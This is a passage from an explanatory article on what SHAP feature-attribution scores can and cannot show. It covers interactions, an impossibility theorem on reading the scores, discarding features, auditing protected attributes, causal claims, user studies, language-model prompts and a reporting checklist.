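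In the developers' example, a model predicts whether a patient can receive a medication. The prediction is yes if the patient is older than 5 and either is no older than 30 or has not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, being 25 is enough to guarantee a yes, so vaccination is irrelevant by the definition of Huang and colleagues. PyXAI finds two explanations: "older than 5 and no older than 30" and "older than 5 and unvaccinated". The developers argue that these more general conditions help a doctor find mistakes in the model. A doctor who knows that children should not have the medication would see that the model allows it for a six-year-old.

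This disagreement also affects corrected SHAP scores. If the players are the two features, age scores 1 and vaccination scores 0. If the players are the three conditions, "older than 5" scores 2/3, and "no older than 30" and "unvaccinated" each score 1/6. Vaccination is irrelevant in the first case but relevant in the second, even though the model, the patient and the requirement of a guarantee are the same.

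## What can a user infer from SHAP scores?

An exact SHAP score is an average change in the model's expected output. It is a limited guide to what users often want to know, such as what would happen if they changed the feature, left it out of the model or intervened on it in the real world. The scores compress the values of $2^n$ coalitions into $n$ numbers, so models that behave quite differently can have the same scores.

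### Two models with the same scores

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair bits. The "exactly one" model outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The additive model outputs $x_1/2 + (1-x_2)/2$. At (1,0), both models output 1.

| | Exactly one | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the empty coalition | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of $x_1$ alone | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Value of $x_2$ alone | 1/2 | 3/4 |
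| Value of both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of each feature | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Output after changing one feature | 0 | 1/2 |
| Output after changing both | 1 | 0 |

A user who sees only the prediction, the average output and the scores cannot tell these models apart. But changing both features leaves the "exactly one" model's output at 1 and lowers the additive model's output from 1 to 0.

The models differ because the features of the "exactly one" model *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict this model's output, so the whole rise of 1/2 comes when the second bit is added. The Shapley formula splits the rise equally because each feature is added second in half of the orders. The quantity $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$ measures the interaction. It is 1/2 for the "exactly one" model and 0 for the additive one,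 so reporting it with the scores would distinguish the two models.

SHAP scores lose more information as the number of features grows. A model with ten binary features has 1,024 outputs, but the prediction and the ten scores give only 11 linear equations for those outputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead.

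### Changing a high-scoring feature

Changing the feature with the highest score may not change the prediction. For $x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$ at (1,1), both features score 1/8, but changing either one leaves the output at 1. A score is also not the change in the prediction when the feature increases by one unit, although Sarpong and Commey found published papers that read it that way. Even for a linear model with independent features, that change is the weight $w_i$, whereas the score is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$.

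Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, prove a general result about such inferences. It applies to all methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. This is the efficiency axiom.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

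Interventional SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP can violate linearity when features are dependent, for example by giving credit to an unused copy of another feature.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value, and who has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises or that it falls. It assumes that the feature can take values further away than $\delta$ and that some of the background data lie there. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either hypothesis near the instance and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this last condition.

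The user may apply any rule to the scores to choose between the hypotheses. The rule's *specificity* is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it accepts the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

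Flipping a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

We can see why with a single feature $t$, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the instance $t = 0$. Suppose the model outputs $t$ between −1/2 and 1/2, then runs in a straight line to −4 at each end of the range. Its output at the instance is 0 and its average output is −1, so the score is 1. The mirror image of this model, which outputs $-t$ near the instance, has the same output at 0 and the same average, so its score is also 1. Yet a small increase in $t$ raises the output of the original model and lowers that of its mirror image. If we replace −4 with $-4s$, both models score $s$, so we can produce any score we like without changing how either model behaves near the instance. A rule based on the score must accept "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both models, so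 its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$.

The theorem does not show that the axioms contradict one another, although Sarpong and Commey's summary suggests that it does. It concerns the worst case, and for linear models the scores do show how the output responds to changes in a feature. But the sign of a score can mislead even for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models $ax^k - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the average of $x^k$ in the background data is between 1/2 and 1, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of these models. For example, with $k = 2$, an average $x$ of 0 and an average $x^2$ of 3/4, the output rises with $x$ whenever $a > 1/2$, but the score is positive only if $a > 4$, so the signs disagree for about 31% of the models.

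Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images, and explained 20 predictions per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's average output above and below the feature's original value. Estimated SHAP scores predicted the better direction little better than chance in almost all experiments. On some tabular data sets, simple slopes of the model did much better.

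This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem, which covers every way of reading the scores. The experiment refutes only one common way, which is to raise a feature if its score exceeds a threshold, and that rule would fail even for a linear model. Suppose a linear model favours high incomes and an applicant earns less than average. The income score is negative, so a user applying the rule with a threshold of zero would lower the income. A user who knew that the model was linear could correct this by dividing the score by the difference between the applicant's income and the average.

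Running the model again with the changed feature is more reliable than inferring the effect from SHAP scores. One query shows how the output would change if an applicant earned $5,000 more. Checking a range of changes takes more queries, but a limit on how fast the output can change makes it harder to miss a large effect between the tested values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change to a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, alters the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output changes no faster than the input, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the size of the group.

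### Dropping a low-scoring feature

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP scores of each feature over a data set and discard features with a low average. A score of zero for one prediction doesn't justify discarding a feature, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that even interventional scores of zero for every row of the data don't justify it. For data on a ring, they used a linear program to construct a model that depends on a feature whose score is zero at every point of the ring.

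A smaller example has four equally common rows, (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and the model $x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$. The table lists the model's outputs, with brackets around those for inputs that never occur.

| | $x_2 = -1$ | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | (−3) | 1 | (−3) |
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| $x_1 = -1$ | (3) | −1 | (3) |

The output equals $x_1$ in all four rows, yet the interventional score of $x_1$ is zero in every row. At (1,0), fixing $x_1 = 1$ first lowers the expected output from 0 to −1, because half of the rows have $x_2 = \pm 1$. Fixing $x_1$ after $x_2 = 0$ raises it from 0 to 1. The two changes cancel, and $x_2$ gets the whole score of 1. A user who dropped $x_1$ could no longer tell (1,0) from (−1,0), where the outputs are 1 and −1.

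The trick depends on outputs for inputs that never occur, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examine the scores at those inputs. They consider all combinations of the values that the features take in the data, and prove that a feature's score is zero on all of them if and only if the model ignores the feature on all of them. They write the score as $A - B$, where $A$ averages the values of coalitions that contain the feature and $B$ averages the values of those that don't. $B$ never depends on the feature's value, so if the scores are all zero, $A$ doesn't either. The hard part is to show that the model must then ignore the feature.

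For scores that are small but not zero, they average the scores over shuffled data. Randomly permuting each column of the data table separately makes the features independent while preserving how often each value occurs. In our example, on average a quarter of the shuffled rows are inputs like (1,1), where the score of $x_1$ is 2 or −2, so its average absolute score is 1/2 instead of 0.

If a model's output lies between 0 and 1 and a feature's average absolute score is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. A similar bound, with an additional term for how far the estimates are from convergence, holds for Kernel SHAP no matter how poorly its estimates match the exact scores.

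The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(4d^2)$, because always predicting 1/2 already gives a mean squared error of at most 1/4. That threshold is 0.0025 for ten features and 0.000025 for 100. The bound also applies to the average error over shuffled data. In our example, each row is twice as common in the real data as in the shuffled data, so the error on real data could be twice as large. With many dependent features, the factor can be much larger.

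Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for discarding features. A more direct test is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the errors. Retraining also identifies redundant features, which can have high SHAP scores. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is $ZW$ plus noise, $Z$ and $W$ are independent, and $Q$ is a proxy for $Z$ with correlation $\rho$. Once we know $Z$ and $W$, $Q$ adds nothing. But if the value of a coalition is the variance it explains, $Q$ gets a Shapley value of $\rho^2/6$, because it helps predict the outcome when $W$ is known and $Z$ isn't. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend measuring what a feature adds to all the others to decide whether to collect it, and using Shapley values to divide credit among several measurements of the same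 thing.

Even a good test on one model may not establish whether a feature is useful. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*.

### Ruling out the use of a protected attribute

Zero scores for ethnicity or sex aren't enough to show that a model doesn't use them, though a company might cite such scores as evidence. For example, if $x_1$ were the protected attribute in the model $x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$, its interventional score would be zero for every person in the data, although the output always equals the attribute. Scores on shuffled data would reveal the dependence. An auditor can also change only the attribute in each record and rerun the model, which reveals any direct effect on those records.

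Neither test rules out discrimination through other features. A model that never receives a person's ethnicity can still use their postcode as a proxy. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, a study of Indian hospital records, acknowledges that SHAP cannot rule out proxy variables or indirect leaks of the diagnosis into the inputs. Conditional scores can help find proxies, but a non-zero conditional score does not prove that the model uses the attribute. An auditor has to compare the model's decisions and errors across groups to find out whether the groups fare differently.

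### From prediction to cause

A feature can matter greatly to a prediction without causing the outcome. For example, the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* lists vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, among the predictors that explanations of sepsis models most often highlight. Doctors give these drugs to the sickest patients, so a model can correctly associate them with death even if they save lives. The model's SHAP scores would not justify withholding treatment. This applies even to interventional scores, because computing them changes the model's input, not the patient's treatment.

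*An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* uses walking speed as a predictor of cognitive impairment and warns that its high SHAP score does not mean that getting patients to walk faster would lower their risk. *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma* notes that scores can be unstable when predictors overlap, as when bilirubin appears both as a separate variable and as part of a composite liver score.

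Shapley values can address a causal question if the value function is causal. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses them to divide *confounding*, the distortion caused when a variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, among variables. In a synthetic data set with four variables, the exact Shapley values were large for the true confounder and close to zero for the others. This causal meaning depends on the value function and its assumptions, so SHAP scores for an ordinary prediction don't have it.

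### Checks against known answers

Researchers rarely know what a correct explanation would be, but Higgs and colleagues calculated one for a neural network they trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. They used the equations to derive one reference for how sensitive the forecast is to each variable and others for how much each variable contributes relative to a baseline.

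The matching reference for exact Shapley values, computed with the average state as the baseline, was the one for contributions relative to a chosen baseline. For all but one of the methods tested, the sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with those in the matching reference, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with those in a reference of a different kind. Scores that are accurate for one question can therefore be a poor guide to another.

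The network's explanations tended to differ most from the equations where its forecasts were best. In stable regions of the system, small errors do not grow, so a network that has learned the wrong relationships can still forecast well. A user therefore cannot conclude from good predictions alone that the scores describe the system and not just the model.

In medicine, researchers more often compare scores with expert knowledge. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* compares the ten most important terms in a classifier of Chinese clinical notes with the conditions listed in a guideline. Two terms, "anticoagulation" and "trauma", matched directly, and the other eight matched only indirectly. The researchers flagged one of the eight, "meniscus injury", as a possible artefact. This is a good use of the scores because it gives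 the researchers a specific term to investigate.

### How people respond to the scores

Users often like SHAP explanations, but most studies do not test whether users understand them. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many cardiovascular professionals found that the scores agreed with their clinical experience, although some first needed the numbers explained. Such agreement is reassuring, but it can also make people less likely to look for errors.

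In a survey for *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model, and nine said they would be comfortable using the model as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not test whether the reports helped them recognise wrong predictions. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules. Those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied, but the researchers did not check whether the nurses interpreted the scores correctly.

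The fraud-detection study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, which found higher confidence but no reliable gain in accuracy, also tested whether standard technical measures of explanation quality predict what users find helpful. These include *sparsity*, which is high if a few features get most of the credit, and *faithfulness*, which measures whether removing high-scoring features makes the model less certain. Both poorly predicted how clear users found an explanation and how confident they felt. Developers who choose a method by such measures alone may therefore not choose the one that helps users most.

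Evidence that SHAP improves medical care is also scarce. In the sepsis review, 64 studies reported an explanation method, most often SHAP, but few linked the results to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review of 169 studies, found only 16 with an explicit explanation method. It concluded that having such a method did not show that the explanations were meaningful, stable or useful.

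### Prompts for language models

To apply Shapley values to a language model's prompt, a user has to choose what to explain and what to treat as the players. The quantity to explain could be the probability of the next *token* (a word or part of a word), the probability of a whole answer or whether the answer is correct. The players could be tokens, sentences, retrieved documents or worked examples in the prompt, and scores for one kind of player are not comparable with scores for another. Random sampling can also produce different answers to the same prompt. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for language models largely an open problem.

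Words interact strongly, so the problem with the "exactly one" model arises here too. In "not bad", "not" reverses the meaning of "bad", and separate scores for the two words do not show this. Scoring the phrase as a unit avoids the problem but requires someone to decide which words belong together.

### Sound uses and what to disclose

SHAP scores have two well-supported uses. The first is to describe how a prediction differs from the average for a stated group. For example, a lender can say that, compared with all applicants, this applicant's income lowered the model's output by a certain amount, averaged over the orders in which the features could become known. The second is to generate hypotheses, provided that someone then tests them. The right test depends on what the user wants to infer. A user can rerun the model to predict the effect of a change, retrain it to decide whether to drop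 a feature, or use an experiment or a causal analysis to learn about causes.

Even a description based on SHAP scores is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers computed them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reports and illustrate it with a hypothetical credit model.

| What to report | Entry for the credit model |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
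| Features and how they are grouped | 14 columns of the data table |
| Reference or background data | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Algorithm or sampling method | TreeSHAP |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity and others |
| Approximation error | None, because the computation is exact |
| Sanity check | Scores change when the model's weights are randomised |
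| Measure of faithfulness or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The entry on approximation error is too optimistic, because TreeSHAP only approximates the scores for a probability and the 1,000 background rows are a sample. A real report should state which output the scores are exact for and how much they vary across background samples.

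The checklist does not cover interactions. With two features, a report could list the four coalition values, which would distinguish the "exactly one" model from the additive one. With more features, it could give the largest pairwise interactions and the model's actual outputs after a few realistic changes to the instance.
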